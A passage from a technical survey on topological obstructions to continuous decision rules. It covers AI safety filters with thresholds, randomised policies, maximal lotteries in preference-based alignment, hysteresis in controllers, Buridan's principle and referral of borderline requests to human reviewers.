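For a less trivial test, they fitted a smooth surface to the scores and built a filter that moves cells at 89.5° to the direction of steepest descent. It had ℓ = 0.86 and K = 1.05, so ℓ(K + 1) was about 1.8, far below the measured slope G of 23.6. The theorem predicted that 3 cells would stay unsafe, and all 3 did, but 68 cells in total were unsafe after filtering. The test is weak evidence about useful filters, because this one was designed to move cells almost sideways. It also moved all 82 cells, including safe ones, although the theorem applies only to filters that leave safe inputs unchanged.

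The remaining filters could move a cell by up to a fixed number of grid steps, and Bhatt and colleagues classify them as discontinuous. The theorem yields no positive prediction for these filters because ℓ equalled the largest slope on the grid.

| Largest move allowed, in grid steps | Cells still strictly unsafe |
|---|---|
| 0 (identity) | 66 |
| 1 | 55 |
| 2 | 47 |
| 3 | 29 |
| 5 | 3 |
| 8 | 0 |
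| 12 | 0 |

The filter with a range of 8 steps therefore succeeded completely by this measure, which counts a score of exactly τ as acceptable. Its measured Lipschitz constant was 8.6. A jump and a steep slope look the same on a finite grid, so a steep enough continuous filter could produce the same results.

The grid is also too coarse to test the main theorem closely, since even the boundary cell nearest to the threshold differed from it by 0.375. On GPT-5 Mini, no score exceeded 0.5, so at that threshold no inputs were strictly unsafe and the theorem did not apply. Bhatt and colleagues recommend aiming for this kind of situation by training a model and choosing a threshold so that a response at the threshold is harmless, such as a polite refusal. They also extend the main theorem to some random filters.

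### Broader impossibility claims

Two papers from 2025 argue that geometry makes safe AI impossible in general, with or without a filter. *On the Mathematical Impossibility of Safe Universal Approximators* (Yao, 2025) argues that any network able to approximate every continuous function must have "catastrophic" points almost everywhere. A point is catastrophic in this sense if the output there is highly sensitive to the input, whether or not the output is harmful.

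For networks of ReLU units, which return max(0, x), Yao counts the boundaries where a unit switches on. By this count, over 40% of the input space of a network with 100 units and two inputs is unstable under changes of 0.01. But a ReLU unit's output is continuous at its boundary, and only the slope changes abruptly there. If x rises from −0.001 to 0.001, the output rises from 0 to 0.001.

Yao also assumes that useful tasks require "generic" functions, and that these have singularities densely packed throughout the input space. But a typical smooth function with a single numerical output has only isolated critical points, where its slope is zero in every direction. The paper measures complexity by the number of units or parameters, and its formula gives a maximum safe complexity of about 0.00003. By that limit no network is safe, even one with a single unit that always returns the same refusal.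 Yao concedes that networks are useful in practice and that random inputs rarely trigger the predicted failures.

Yao (2025) argues in *The Alignment Trap* that safe policies have measure zero, so a policy drawn at random from a continuous distribution would almost never be safe. Yao assumes that a safe policy causes no harm on any input, and that at least one safety rule depends on facts about the world missing from the training data. Yao also assumes that models can fit any pattern on a large finite set of inputs, and that society's tolerance for error shrinks to zero as AI becomes more capable. Yao argues that the results also hold for small positive error rates.

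A set of measure zero can still contain policies, and these need not be hard to reach, because developers do not choose policies at random. Developers can also build a constraint into the network with a layer like the one in SOC-Net. The network then satisfies the constraint whatever its weights are, so every network in the space is permitted. This works only for requirements that developers can write down in a suitable form, and Yao's argument is mainly about requirements that they cannot write down that way.

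## Randomised choice

If only the two ends of an interval are safe, no deterministic continuous filter can leave both ends unchanged and return only safe outputs, but a randomised filter can. On the interval from 0 to 1, for example, the filter can send input x to 1 with probability x and to 0 otherwise. This leaves both ends unchanged and returns only safe outputs, and the probabilities vary continuously with x.

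A randomised rule like this one assigns each input a probability distribution over actions, and a machine then draws one action from it. Randomising helps because the distributions over any set form a convex set. If P and Q give probability only to acceptable actions, so does the mixture tP + (1 − t)Q for every t between 0 and 1. Mixing closes the gap between two separate points, since the distributions over them form a complete interval from "always the first" to "always the second". It also fills the hole in a circle, since every distribution over the circle can be moved in a straight line to the uniform one.

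The vehicle that must pass an obstacle on the left at x = 0 and on the right at x = 1 can therefore pass on the right with probability x and on the left otherwise, so it never crashes.

### How close two distributions are

Whether a randomised rule is continuous depends on how we measure the distance between distributions. Total variation compares the probabilities action by action. Wasserstein distance also accounts for how far apart the actions are. It is the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other.

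A randomised rule can return each square root of a point on the circle with probability one half. If the point's angle changes by 2°, each root moves by 1°, so the Wasserstein distance between the two distributions is 0.017. Their total variation distance is 1, the maximum, because they have no action in common. The rule is continuous in Wasserstein distance, and a full turn swaps the two roots, which leaves the distribution unchanged. A ship that picks its heading uniformly from all directions also follows a continuous rule, even on a whole sphere. For a finite list of actions, the same rules are continuous under both distances.

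Michael's selection theorem also applies to randomised choice when acceptable sets have gaps or holes, if Wasserstein distance is used to compare distributions. Suppose the acceptable sets are non-empty and closed, lie in a bounded region of finite-dimensional space, and vary lower hemicontinuously. Then the set of probability distributions over each acceptable set is closed and convex. It also varies lower hemicontinuously, because each action in a distribution's support has acceptable actions close to it at nearby inputs. The theorem therefore guarantees a continuous randomised selection.

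Randomising doesn't help when acceptable actions vanish abruptly. If −1 is the only acceptable action for x below 0, and 1 is the only one for x above 0, a rule confined to acceptable actions has only one action available on each side, so it still jumps from −1 to 1 at 0.

### The actions drawn can still differ sharply

A vehicle can randomise by drawing a number u uniformly between 0 and 1 and passing on the right if u is below x. Two vehicles at x = 0.5 that draw independently choose different sides half the time. A designer can make such differences rarer between similar positions by having vehicles share the same u. Vehicles at x = 0.50 and x = 0.51 then choose different sides only 1% of the time. But for any fixed u, the rule is deterministic and jumps from left to right at x = u, so randomising changes where the jump occurs without removing it.

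Averaging the draws would undo the benefit, because it would steer the vehicle into the obstacle.

### Random outputs that stay inside a set

Neural networks can use the same idea. The attention step of a transformer computes a weighted average of stored points, which can fall outside the permitted set if that set is not convex. In *Universal Approximation Under Constraints is Possible with Transformers*, Kratsios, Liu and colleagues (2021) instead use the weights as probabilities for drawing one of the stored points, so every output is permitted if every stored point is.

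They prove that such a network can approximate any continuous function into a closed, bounded set as closely as desired, and they describe randomness as key to overcoming topological obstructions. For networks that must pick an output with the lowest possible loss, they prove that the outputs are permitted at every input, but guarantee that they are nearly optimal only outside a set of inputs with some small chosen probability. That exception allows for the jumps that occur at ties. In tests with outputs restricted to a sphere, their network outperformed two standard ones on a combined measure of error and distance from the sphere.

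Part of their construction is a random projection. This is a Lipschitz map that leaves every permitted point where it is and sends every other point to a distribution over permitted points. Random projections exist even for sets that have no retraction. Take the disc of radius 2 in which an input is safe if it is at least 1 away from the centre. A filter can leave safe inputs alone and treat an input in the hole, at distance r from the centre, as follows:

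- With probability r, it moves the input straight out to the inner edge.
- Otherwise, it picks a point on the inner edge uniformly at random.

At the centre the choice is completely random, and at the edge it is certain. This filter is continuous, with a Lipschitz constant below 2 in Wasserstein distance, and all its outputs are safe. No deterministic continuous filter can produce only safe outputs while leaving the ring unchanged.

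The drawback is that an input at r = 0.9 has a 10% chance of being sent to an arbitrary point on the edge, possibly on the far side of the hole. A prompt filter that worked this way would sometimes replace a request with an unrelated one.

### Random filters and a strict threshold

The filter for the disc counts inputs on the inner edge as safe. If outputs must instead score strictly below the safety threshold τ, randomising the filter does not remove the obstruction. Bhatt and colleagues prove this using the average score g(x) of the filter's outputs at input x. Suppose the input space is connected and contains both safe and unsafe inputs, g is continuous, and g(x) equals the original score f(x) at every safe input. Then there is an input z with f(z) = g(z) = τ.

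The proof is the same as for deterministic filters that reword safe prompts without changing their scores, except that g(x) replaces the score of the single output.

Since the average score at z is τ, the output either scores exactly τ with certainty or has some chance of scoring above τ. Bhatt and colleagues conclude that a filter that is truly random at z must sometimes make things worse. This conclusion applies only to filters that reword safe prompts while preserving their average score. If a filter leaves safe prompts unchanged and its distribution varies continuously, it must return z with certainty.

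An average score can also hide unsafe outputs. If a filter's outputs score 0 nine times out of ten and 1 otherwise, the average is 0.1, well below a threshold of 0.5, even though a tenth of the outputs are unsafe.

Bhatt and colleagues note that the theorem does not apply to a filter whose probability of rejecting a prompt jumps. Nor does it apply to a continuous filter that alters some safe inputs. Suppose f(x) = x and τ = 0.5, and the filter replaces x with 0 with a probability that rises steadily from 0 at x = 0.4 to 1 at x = 0.5 and stays at 1 for larger x. All its outputs score below 0.5, but it sometimes replaces safe inputs between 0.4 and 0.5.

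### Softmax policies

When a model is trained on a reward, an entropy bonus makes the best policy a continuous function of that reward. The bonus is α times the policy's entropy, a measure of how evenly the policy spreads its probability. The best policy takes action a in state s with probability proportional to exp(Q(s, a)/α), where the value Q includes future bonuses. This is a softmax policy with temperature α.

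Xu proves that if no reward changes by more than ε, the total variation distance between the old and new policies at any state is at most

ε / (2α(1 − γ)),

where γ is the discount factor. The values Q change by at most ε/(1 − γ), as they do without the bonus, and if no value changes by more than d, the softmax probabilities change by at most d/(2α) in total variation distance.

With α = 0.1 and γ = 0, the bound is 5ε, so changing each reward by up to 0.01 moves at most 5% of the probability. This is nearly the best possible bound. If two actions tie, and one's reward rises by 0.01 while the other's falls by the same amount, their probabilities change from 50% each to 54.98% and 45.02%.

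The drawback of a softmax policy is that it gives every action some probability. Suppose two good actions tie and a third is worse by 0.5. At α = 0.1, the third action has a weight of exp(−5) = 0.0067, compared with 1 for each good action, so the model picks it about 0.3% of the time. If each token in a 1,000-token response is an independent choice like this, about 97% of responses contain at least one bad token.

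The number of bad actions matters too. The table compares one bad action with 1,000, all worse than the two good ones by 0.5.

| α | Most probability a reward change of 0.01 can move | Chance of a bad draw, one bad action | Chance of a bad draw, 1,000 bad actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5% | 0.34% | 77% |
| 0.05 | 10% | 0.002% | 2.2% |
| 0.01 | 50% | under 10⁻²¹ | under 10⁻¹⁸ |

Lowering the temperature makes bad draws rare but makes the policy more sensitive to the reward. Xu also warns that a softmax policy may be less decisive and can give noticeable probability to subtly flawed or fabricated content if the reward model barely penalises it.

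A distribution confined to acceptable actions avoids part of this problem. Suppose a designer measures each action's shortfall from the best value, accepts actions with a shortfall below 0.25, and makes their probabilities proportional to 0.25 minus the shortfall. The two good actions then get 50% each, and the model never draws an action that is worse by 0.5, however many such actions there are. If one good action earns a bonus of 0.01, the shares become 51% and 49%. The policy is continuous because an action's probability falls to zero as its shortfall approaches 0.25. A uniform draw from the exactly optimal actions has no such gradual decline, so its probabilities jump when a tie breaks. The confined policy would still draw a harmful action if the reward model gave it a high value.

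### Drawing one person's preference

Randomising also avoids the impossibility of combining preferences on a circle. The simplest method is to pick one person uniformly at random and adopt that person's preference. Brandl, Brandt and Seedig (2015), in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice*, discuss this rule for choices among finitely many options, where it is known as random dictatorship.

Suppose two people want to travel in directions p and q, and a rule picks each direction with probability one half. The rule is anonymous because swapping the two people doesn't change the probabilities, and unanimous because it always picks p if both want p. It is also continuous because turning p or q slightly changes the distribution only slightly in Wasserstein distance.

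This rule doesn't contradict Chichilnisky's theorem, because it returns a lottery over preferences instead of a single preference. The degree proof doesn't apply because the set of lotteries over the circle has no hole.

Each draw gives one person exactly what they want, so if one person wants 1° and another wants 3°, they never get the compromise of 2°. Two people who want opposite directions are treated equally only before the draw. Brandl and colleagues expect that lotteries would be highly controversial in a presidential election, but consider them more suitable for frequent, low-stakes decisions, such as where coworkers have lunch or which song an internet radio station plays next. The probabilities can also represent shares of time or money, which removes the need for a draw.

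Random dictatorship gives people no reason to lie, since a person's report matters only if the draw selects that person. But it gives every minority favourite some chance of being chosen. If one annotator in a hundred prefers a harmful answer, a model that follows a randomly drawn annotator gives that answer 1% of the time.

### Maximal lotteries and majority cycles

A maximal lottery takes majorities into account. Let M(x, y) be the share of people who prefer x to y minus the share who prefer y to x. A lottery p is maximal if no lottery q beats it on average, meaning that the average of M(x, y) is at least zero for every q when we draw x from p and y from q. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, at least one maximal lottery always exists.

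If one option beats every other by a majority, the only maximal lottery picks it with certainty. Brandl and colleagues cite evidence that most real elections have such a winner, so maximal lotteries would rarely randomise. They do so when majorities form a Condorcet cycle. Suppose people prefer red to blue, blue to green, and green to red, each by two to one. Let a lottery give these colours probabilities r, b and g. Against red, the lottery gains when it draws green and loses when it draws blue, so it at least ties with red only if g ≥ b. Similarly, it at least ties with blue only if r ≥ g, and with green only if b ≥ r. All three conditions hold only if each colour has probability one third.

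When the majorities in a cycle differ in size, each colour's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. The lottery changes gradually while the cycle lasts, but it can jump when the cycle breaks. Suppose red's lead over blue and blue's lead over green both stay at one third while green's lead over red shrinks to zero. Blue's probability falls to zero, and red and green approach 50% each. Once red leads green by any margin, it beats both other colours, and its probability jumps to 100%.

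Brandl and colleagues call the rule continuous in a weaker sense. Their version returns the set of all maximal lotteries, which is upper hemicontinuous, so limits of maximal lotteries are still maximal. For example, at the exact tie between red and green, every mixture of the two that gives red at least 50% is maximal. They also show that profiles with more than one maximal lottery are negligible, but a rule that must return a single lottery still jumps at some of these profiles.

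Brandl and Brandt (2026) note in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited* that an odd number of voters guarantees a unique maximal lottery. Even then, with two options and 101 voters, one voter changing their mind can move an option's probability from 0 to 100%.

Anyone who accepts two consistency conditions must also accept the jump. Population-consistency requires that if two groups would choose the same lottery, their union may choose it too. Composition-consistency applies to near-identical variants of an option, which every voter ranks next to each other. Adding variants must not change the other options' probabilities, and the variants must divide their option's probability in the same proportions as if they were the only options. Brandl and colleagues prove that, given a few mild requirements, only the maximal lottery rule satisfies both conditions. Random dictatorship satisfies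 only population-consistency.

### Maximal lotteries in AI alignment

Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, propose replacing the usual reward training with a method that produces maximal lotteries, and show that Nash learning from human feedback is one such method. In Nash learning, a model plays a game against another policy, often a version of itself, and wins when people prefer its answer. The game's equilibrium is a maximal lottery when there is no penalty for moving away from the starting model.

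An experiment tested the idea on Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, with a single prompt asking for a favourite colour. It used 2,048 generated comparisons for each simulated population. One copy of the model was then trained on a learned reward and another by self-play.

| Simulated population | Reward training | Self-play |
|---|---|---|
| Two people rank red > green > blue, three rank blue > red > green | Almost always red | Almost always blue |
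| The same people, without green | Almost always blue | Almost always blue |
| The three-way cycle | Always one colour (green in this run) | About 33% each |

In the first population, a majority puts blue first, but red has the highest Borda score because nobody ranks it last. Removing green, which nobody ranks first, reverses the result of reward training. The experiment supports the theory, but it uses only one prompt and three possible answers, so it doesn't test whether self-play finds the equilibrium among the vast number of responses a real chatbot could give.

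In practice, developers add a penalty τ times the KL divergence from the starting model. (This τ has nothing to do with the safety threshold.) Holliday, Lesnikowski and Maura-Rivero (2026), in *An Axiomatic Analysis of DPO and NLHF as Reference-Dependent Probabilistic Voting Rules*, adapt a proof that the equilibrium is then always unique. Since the payoffs vary continuously with people's preferences, the unique equilibrium does too. If a share s of people prefers answer A to answer B, and the starting model gives each answer half the time, the trained model gives A with probability

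1 / (1 + exp(−(s − 0.5)/τ)).

The table compares this with the other two rules.

| Share preferring A | Random dictatorship | Maximal lottery | Nash learning, τ = 0.1 | Nash learning, τ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 40% | 0% | 26.9% | under 0.1% |
| 49% | 49% | 0% | 47.5% | 26.9% |
| 51% | 51% | 100% | 52.5% | 73.1% |
| 60% | 60% | 100% | 73.1% | over 99.9% |

When the penalty is weak, Nash learning shares another oddity of maximal lotteries, in which an option can become less likely when more people prefer it. Suppose 60% of people prefer red to blue, 60% blue to green, and 60% green to red, so each colour has probability one third. If the share that prefers blue to green rises to 70%, the margin between those two colours doubles, and the probabilities become 50% for red and 25% each for blue and green. Holliday and colleagues prove that Nash learning violates monotonicity, the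 condition that rules this out, exactly when τ is below a certain bound. Direct preference optimisation, which fits a model to comparisons without a separate reward model, never violates it.

Halpern and colleagues point out that adding an exact duplicate of an answer doesn't affect a maximal lottery, but adding a near-copy can, however close it is. Suppose 50.1% of people prefer answer A to answer B, so the lottery always picks A. Now add A′, a slightly reworded A. Suppose 60% of people prefer A′ to A, but 50.1% prefer B to A′. The majorities now form a cycle, and each answer's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. The margin between A and A′ is by far the largest, so B's probability rises from 0% to 98%.

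Halpern and colleagues report that, under a standard model of how annotators compare answers, no rule that uses only anonymous comparisons has substantially better worst-case welfare than maximal lotteries. On average, people also prefer a maximal lottery's answer to any other rule's at least half the time.

Letting the user choose among several answers does not necessarily improve on giving one. *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (2026) proves that repeated draws from the Nash policy do not achieve universal alignment, which requires the model's win rate against any single-answer rival to approach 100% as the number of answers grows. For example, if 51% of people prefer A to B, every draw is A, so the other 49% never see B.

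## Rules that jump: switching, noise and delay

If no continuous selection exists and a designer doesn't want to choose actions at random, they can divide the inputs into regions, use a continuous rule in each, and accept jumps at the borders.

### How many continuous rules a problem needs

In *Topological complexity of motion planning*, Farber (2001) counts the rules a robot needs to find a route from any position A to any position B. The topological complexity of a space is the smallest number of open sets that together cover all pairs (A, B), where each set has its own continuous rule for choosing routes.

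A single continuous rule can choose a route between every pair of points exactly when the space is contractible, meaning that it can be continuously shrunk to a point within itself. Given such a rule, fix a starting point A₀ and slide every point B back along its route from A₀, which shrinks the whole space to A₀. Conversely, if the space can be shrunk to a point, the robot can travel from A to B by following A's path to that point and then B's path in reverse.

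A circle is not contractible, so it needs at least two rules, and these two are enough:

- **Shorter arc:** go from A to B by the shorter way round. This is continuous unless A and B are exactly opposite.
- **Fixed direction:** always go clockwise. This is continuous unless A and B are equal, where a tiny shift in B changes the route from almost nothing to almost a full lap.

Together, the two rules cover every pair of points, since no two points are both equal and opposite. A designer could use the shorter arc whenever it is less than 170° long and go clockwise otherwise. As B moves clockwise away from A, the two rules agree at 170°, so the route doesn't jump there. At 190° it jumps from 190° clockwise to 170° anticlockwise, but both routes lead to B.

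Farber proves that two spaces have the same topological complexity if continuous shrinking and stretching can turn one into the other. An island with one lake can shrink to the lake's shore, so the island needs two rules, as the shore does.

An ordinary sphere needs three rules. For opposite points, the second rule has to choose a direction for leaving the starting point, and by the hairy ball theorem no choice is continuous everywhere. A choice can be continuous everywhere except at one starting point, and the third rule handles the pair of opposite points that begins there. A robot arm made of n bars needs n + 1 rules if it moves in a plane and 2n + 1 if it moves in space, so a six-bar arm needs 7 or 13. These numbers don't measure how large the jumps are or how often the robot will be near one.

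### Controllers that keep deciding

Jumps cause more trouble for a feedback controller than for a robot that plans a route once and then follows it, because the controller chooses again at every moment, using only the current state.

Bhat and Bernstein (2000) prove in *A topological obstruction to continuous global stabilization of rotational motion* that no continuous feedback can bring a system with a rotating part to one resting position from every start and also keep it stable there. If such a controller existed, running it from every start would continuously shrink the set of orientations to a point. But that set is a closed, bounded space without an edge, like a circle or a sphere, and no such space is contractible.

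Stability matters in this proof. Suppose a turntable at angle θ always turns in the same direction, at speed sin²(θ/2). Wherever it starts, it slows down as it approaches 0° and comes to rest there. But a small push past 0° sends it round the whole circle again, so 0° is not stable.

Giving the controller a continuous memory doesn't help either. For example, a controller can count full turns and push back in proportion to the total angle. If that angle starts at 720°, the turntable is already where it should be, but the controller still turns it back two full turns, which engineers call unwinding.

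It also occurs in three dimensions, where many controllers represent an orientation by a quaternion, a list of four numbers, and each orientation has two quaternions. Mayhew, Sanfelice and Teel, in *On Quaternion-Based Attitude Control and the Unwinding Phenomenon*, show that under many published controllers the desired orientation is stable when the controller has one of its two quaternions in memory and unstable when it has the other.

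### Noise at the switch

The obvious remedy for unwinding is to turn whichever way is shorter. This rule jumps at 180°, where the shorter way changes from clockwise to anticlockwise.

Mayhew, Sanfelice and Teel (2011), in *Quaternion-Based Hybrid Control for Robust Global Attitude Tracking*, prove that measurement noise, however small, can trap a body at this jump. Their construction shifts every reading by a small amount α towards the other side of the jump. When the body is within α of the jump, the controller responds as if the body were on the other side and turns it back towards the jump.

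Placing the jump elsewhere does not avoid this. Mayhew and Teel (2011), in *On the topological structure of attraction basins for differential inclusions*, show that if topology rules out continuous feedback that reaches the goal from every start, it also rules out discontinuous feedback that does so robustly. If such discontinuous feedback existed, some smooth system would also reach the goal from every start, which is impossible.

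The noise in these proofs is worst-case, but random noise can also do harm. De Priester and colleagues trained a policy to move a point around a circle to a target. With noise of magnitude 0.1, a point that started opposite the target was still near its start after four seconds.

The problem may hardly show up in tests without noise. Tariq and colleagues ran 39 trained policies from random starts in a noise-free simulation. For pure rotations, they looked most closely at orientations up to 157.5° from the goal. Every run that started in the corresponding range reached the goal, even though one policy had a second resting point in that range. Tests from sampled starts are therefore weak evidence of how a policy will behave when noise keeps acting near a switch.

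Measurement error can make a command flicker near the point where a rule switches. Suppose a vehicle steers left when it reads an obstacle's position x as below 0.5 and right otherwise, and each reading has an independent error, spread evenly between −0.05 and 0.05. If x is really 0.5, two successive readings give opposite commands half the time. This falls to 42% at x = 0.52, 18% at 0.54, and zero from 0.55 onwards.

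A steep continuous ramp in place of the jump gives intermediate commands near 0.5, with the risk of driving into the obstacle.

### Two thresholds and a remembered bit

Hysteresis stops the flickering by making it harder to reverse a decision than to keep it. The vehicle stores one bit, its current side. It switches from left to right only when a reading rises above 0.6, and from right to left only when a reading falls below 0.4.

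With errors of up to 0.05, an obstacle at x = 0.5 gives readings between 0.45 and 0.55, so the vehicle never switches. An obstacle at x = 0.6 can make it switch to the right once, but errors of this size can't bring a reading below 0.4. In general, if errors can be as large as e in either direction, the gap between the thresholds must exceed 2e, so that a second switch requires a real change in the obstacle's position relative to the vehicle.

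The remembered bit replaces the single interval of inputs from 0 to 1 with two separate intervals, one from 0 to 0.6 for "currently left" and one from 0.4 to 1 for "currently right". The rule is constant, and therefore continuous, on each interval, and the vehicle switches intervals only when it reaches 0.6 in the first or 0.4 in the second. A discrete memory can therefore succeed where Bhat and Bernstein rule out a continuous one.

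The drawback is that the action depends on history. At x = 0.5, the vehicle goes left if x rose to that value from 0.3 and right if it fell from 0.7. A tester who varies only x and always starts with the same bit will miss half of the behaviour in the middle band. An accident investigator needs a record of the bit as well as the sensor readings.

De Priester and colleagues turned this idea into a training method. The method starts with an ordinary trained policy and finds the points from which that policy sends the system in opposite directions. It divides the states there, extends each part a little way into the other, and trains a separate policy on each. On the circle, one policy covered angles from 0° to about 203°, and the other covered angles from about 157° to 360°. Neither policy has to learn a jump, and the second round of training takes no more computation than the first because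 it starts from the original policy.

The combined controller reached the target under the same noise that had trapped the original policy. In the other example, it steered a vehicle past an obstacle that the original policy had hit. Vehicles that started 0.055 to either side of the centre line passed on whichever side the bit selected, so the two regions overlapped by at least 0.11.

They require the overlap to be wider than the magnitude of the noise, which was 0.1. That is enough for their simulations, but if errors of 0.1 can occur in both directions, the overlap must be wider than 0.2 to rule out repeated switching in the worst case.

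A wider band also makes the system less efficient. In the controller that Mayhew and colleagues propose for rotating bodies, δ is half the width of the band. With δ = 0.1, the controller may turn a body up to 191.5° when turning it 168.5° the other way would be enough. With δ = 0, the band disappears and noise can trap the body again. With δ = 1 or more, the bit never changes, and unwinding returns.

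### Why a decision can take arbitrarily long

Lamport argues that no physical device can always carry out the rule "left if x is below 0.5, otherwise right" within a fixed time. He calls this Buridan's Principle, after the philosopher associated with the story of a donkey that starves between two bales of hay.

Suppose the bales are at 0 and 1, and Aₜ(x) is the donkey's position at time t if it starts at x. A donkey that starts at a bale stays there, so Aₜ(0) = 0 and Aₜ(1) = 1. If the donkey obeys continuous physical laws, Aₜ(x) is a continuous function of x, so it takes every value between 0 and 1. Some starting positions therefore leave the donkey between the bales at time t. This is true for every t, even when t is long enough for the donkey to starve. More time can shrink the range of these starting positions but cannot eliminate it.

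Computer engineers know this as the arbiter problem. An arbiter is a circuit that makes a discrete decision from a continuous input. For example, before each instruction, a computer has to check whether a device such as a keyboard has set a flag requesting service. The flag is a voltage, with 0 volts meaning "no" and 5 volts meaning "yes", and the check may happen just as the voltage passes 2.5. Either answer would be fine, since the computer can serve the device now or one instruction later. The danger is that the arbiter outputs an intermediate voltage, which some circuits treat as "no" and others as "yes".

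If one input drives a flip-flop, the circuit that stores a bit, into one stable state and another input drives it into the other, some input in between leaves it stuck between the two. Designers found this hard to accept. According to a note on *On the Glitch Phenomenon*, engineers knew of the problem in the 1950s, forgot it, and rediscovered it in the early 1970s. Many then believed that continuity was irrelevant because a flip-flop has only two stable states.

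In practice, engineers make the failure rare by waiting. Lamport notes that in a well-designed circuit the probability of indecision falls exponentially with time. A simplified example shows why. Suppose the voltage is equally likely to start anywhere between 0 and 5 volts, its distance from 2.5 volts doubles every nanosecond, and the circuit has decided once that distance reaches 2.5 volts. After t nanoseconds, the circuit is still undecided only if it started within 2.5/2ᵗ volts of the middle, which has probability 1/2ᵗ. The table assumes a million decisions per second.

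| Waiting time | Probability of no decision | Average time between failures |
|---|---|---|
| 10 ns | 1 in 1,024 | 0.001 seconds |
| 30 ns | 1 in 1.1 billion | 18 minutes |
| 60 ns | 1 in 1.2 × 10¹⁸ | 36,500 years |

A computer could instead wait until each decision is finished. That would rarely slow it down, but most computers start each instruction on a clock pulse, which comes whether or not the decision is finished.

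Random noise doesn't solve the problem, because it is as likely to push a circuit onto the balance point as off it. Lamport considers whether quantum mechanics could help, since measuring an electron's spin always gives "up" or "down". In his example, a device sends the electron to one of two detectors according to its spin. To finish within a fixed time, the device must confine the electron's starting position. By the uncertainty principle, the electron then has some chance of moving so fast that it passes between the detectors. The argument covers only this device, and he concedes that he has no general proof. He also grants that no experiment could strictly confirm his principle that such decisions can't be guaranteed within a fixed time, since an arbiter that hasn't decided within a week might still always decide within a year.

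The principle matters little for most software, because a program compares stored numbers whose voltages have already settled. The hard decision happens earlier, when a sensor reading becomes a number, and engineers can allow enough time for it.

Delay matters more when a system has to gather evidence until one option is clearly better. *Physical and Topological Limitations to Rational Choice* points out that the precision needed to compare two options grows without limit as they approach equality. Suppose a developer polls people on which of two answers they prefer, and stops when the lead is about two standard errors. If 60% prefer the first answer, this takes about 100 votes. At 51% it takes about 10,000, and at 50.1% about a million. A fixed limit on the number of votes therefore leaves some close cases undecided, and anyone who can choose the cases can look for those.

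### Where to put the jump

A jump does little harm if the actions on both sides of it are acceptable. The vehicle can safely switch sides at x = 0.5 if it decides once and both sides of the obstacle are open there. It should not switch at the point where the left side closes, because a slight misreading of x could send it into the kerb.

Hysteresis needs a larger region where both sides are open than a single threshold does. Let the thresholds be a and b, with errors of up to e. The vehicle may still be going left when x is as high as b + e, and still going right when x is as low as a − e. Both sides must therefore be open from a − e to b + e. Since b − a has to exceed 2e, this region must be longer than 4e. With e = 0.05, it must be longer than 0.2, and thresholds of 0.4 and 0.6 require both sides to be open from 0.35 to 0.65.

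In motion planning on a circle, the rule that takes the shorter arc from A to B fails only when A and B are opposite, and the rule that always moves in a fixed direction fails only when they are equal. A designer can therefore put the jump between the two rules far from both cases.

If the only acceptable action switches from −1 to 1 at x = 0, any error in reading x near 0 can produce an unacceptable action, even if the rule uses a remembered bit. The designer then needs better measurements or another option.

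### Handing borderline cases to a person

One such option is to let a person decide. Suppose a chatbot estimates how dangerous a request is on a scale from 0 to 1, with errors of up to 0.05. Answering is acceptable up to 0.45, and refusing is acceptable from 0.55. Between those values, a person needs to look at the details. No single threshold for switching from answering to refusing works, because neither action is acceptable at 0.5.

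Suppose the chatbot now answers when its estimate is below 0.4, refuses when it is above 0.6, and passes the request to a reviewer otherwise. An estimate below 0.4 means the true value is below 0.45, so answering is acceptable. An estimate above 0.6 means the true value is above 0.55, so refusing is acceptable.

The band replaces one edge with two. At 0.4, a tiny change in the estimate can switch the outcome between an answer and a referral, and at 0.6 between a referral and a refusal. Because of errors in the estimate, requests with true values anywhere from 0.35 to 0.65 may go to the reviewer, so these edges are harmless only if referral is acceptable over that whole range.

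Waiting for a reviewer may not be safe. If a user asks what to do about an accidental overdose and the reviewer replies the next day, a small error at the lower edge turns prompt help into a dangerous delay. Similarly, if a car hands control to its passenger one second before an obstacle, the handover itself can cause a crash. In such cases the designer has to move the edge to where waiting is safe or make the reviewer faster.

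Referral doesn't avoid Buridan's Principle either. People often suggest to Lamport that a driver who can't decide whether to cross a railway line should simply stop. He replies that the driver must then decide whether the case is undecidable, which is another discrete decision based on a continuous input. A crossing gate doesn't remove the problem, because it may come down on a hesitating driver's car and slow it enough for the train to hit it.

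Lamport's driver avoids this by slowing down gradually before a tree, so there is no threshold at which the driver must choose to stop. A referral system can do the same only if it can hand over control gradually, for instance by slowing a vehicle while a person takes over.

The band must also be at least 0.2 wide, to cover the gap of 0.1 in which neither automatic action is acceptable and the possible error of 0.05 at each end. If estimates are spread evenly from 0 to 1, a band of this width sends 20% of all requests to the reviewers. Perfect measurements would cut that share to 10%, which is still too much for a team that can review only 5%.

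Reviewers may find many of these requests easy, because they can ask questions and consider facts that the estimate leaves out. The requests that are still finely balanced after that will take them longest. Lamport describes a psychology paper on how long people take to choose between two alternatives. According to its formula, which fitted the data perfectly, the time grew to infinity as the alternatives became equal, but the author drew a curve with a finite peak and never mentioned the difference. A developer who estimates the reviewers' workload from ordinary requests could similarly underestimate the time they need, because the band selects close cases.

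## What an adversary can exploit

Random noise reaches a rule's jumps and steep slopes only by chance, but an adversary can look for them. When a rule combines preferences, a participant may report a false preference to get a better result. When a model classifies inputs, an attacker may alter an input slightly to change the answer. Continuity alone does not determine whether the adversary succeeds in either case.

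### Getting any result with a false report

Suppose people's preferences are points on a circle or sphere, and a continuous, unanimous rule combines them into one. Chichilnisky proved in 1983 that at least one person is then a manipulator, who can obtain any result by choosing the right report, whatever the others report. Lauwers derives this from degrees, which count how many times the result wraps around the sphere as one person's report sweeps over it.

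1. Under a continuous, unanimous rule, the individual degrees add up to 1, so at least one person has a degree other than zero.
2. Fix everyone else's reports, and suppose this person could not obtain some result r. All the results within their reach would then lie on the sphere without r.
3. A sphere with a point missing can shrink continuously to a point. The map from this person's report to the result could therefore deform into a constant map, which has degree zero.
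4. This contradicts step 1, so the person can obtain every result.

The rule a + b − c combines three people's angles. If the first person wants 0° and the others report 20° and 50°, an honest report gives −30°, but a report of 30° gives 0°. The rule's degrees in the three reports are 1, 1 and −1, and since none is zero, all three people are manipulators. If two of them want different results, no set of reports is stable, because at least one of the two is not getting the result they want and can change their report to get it.

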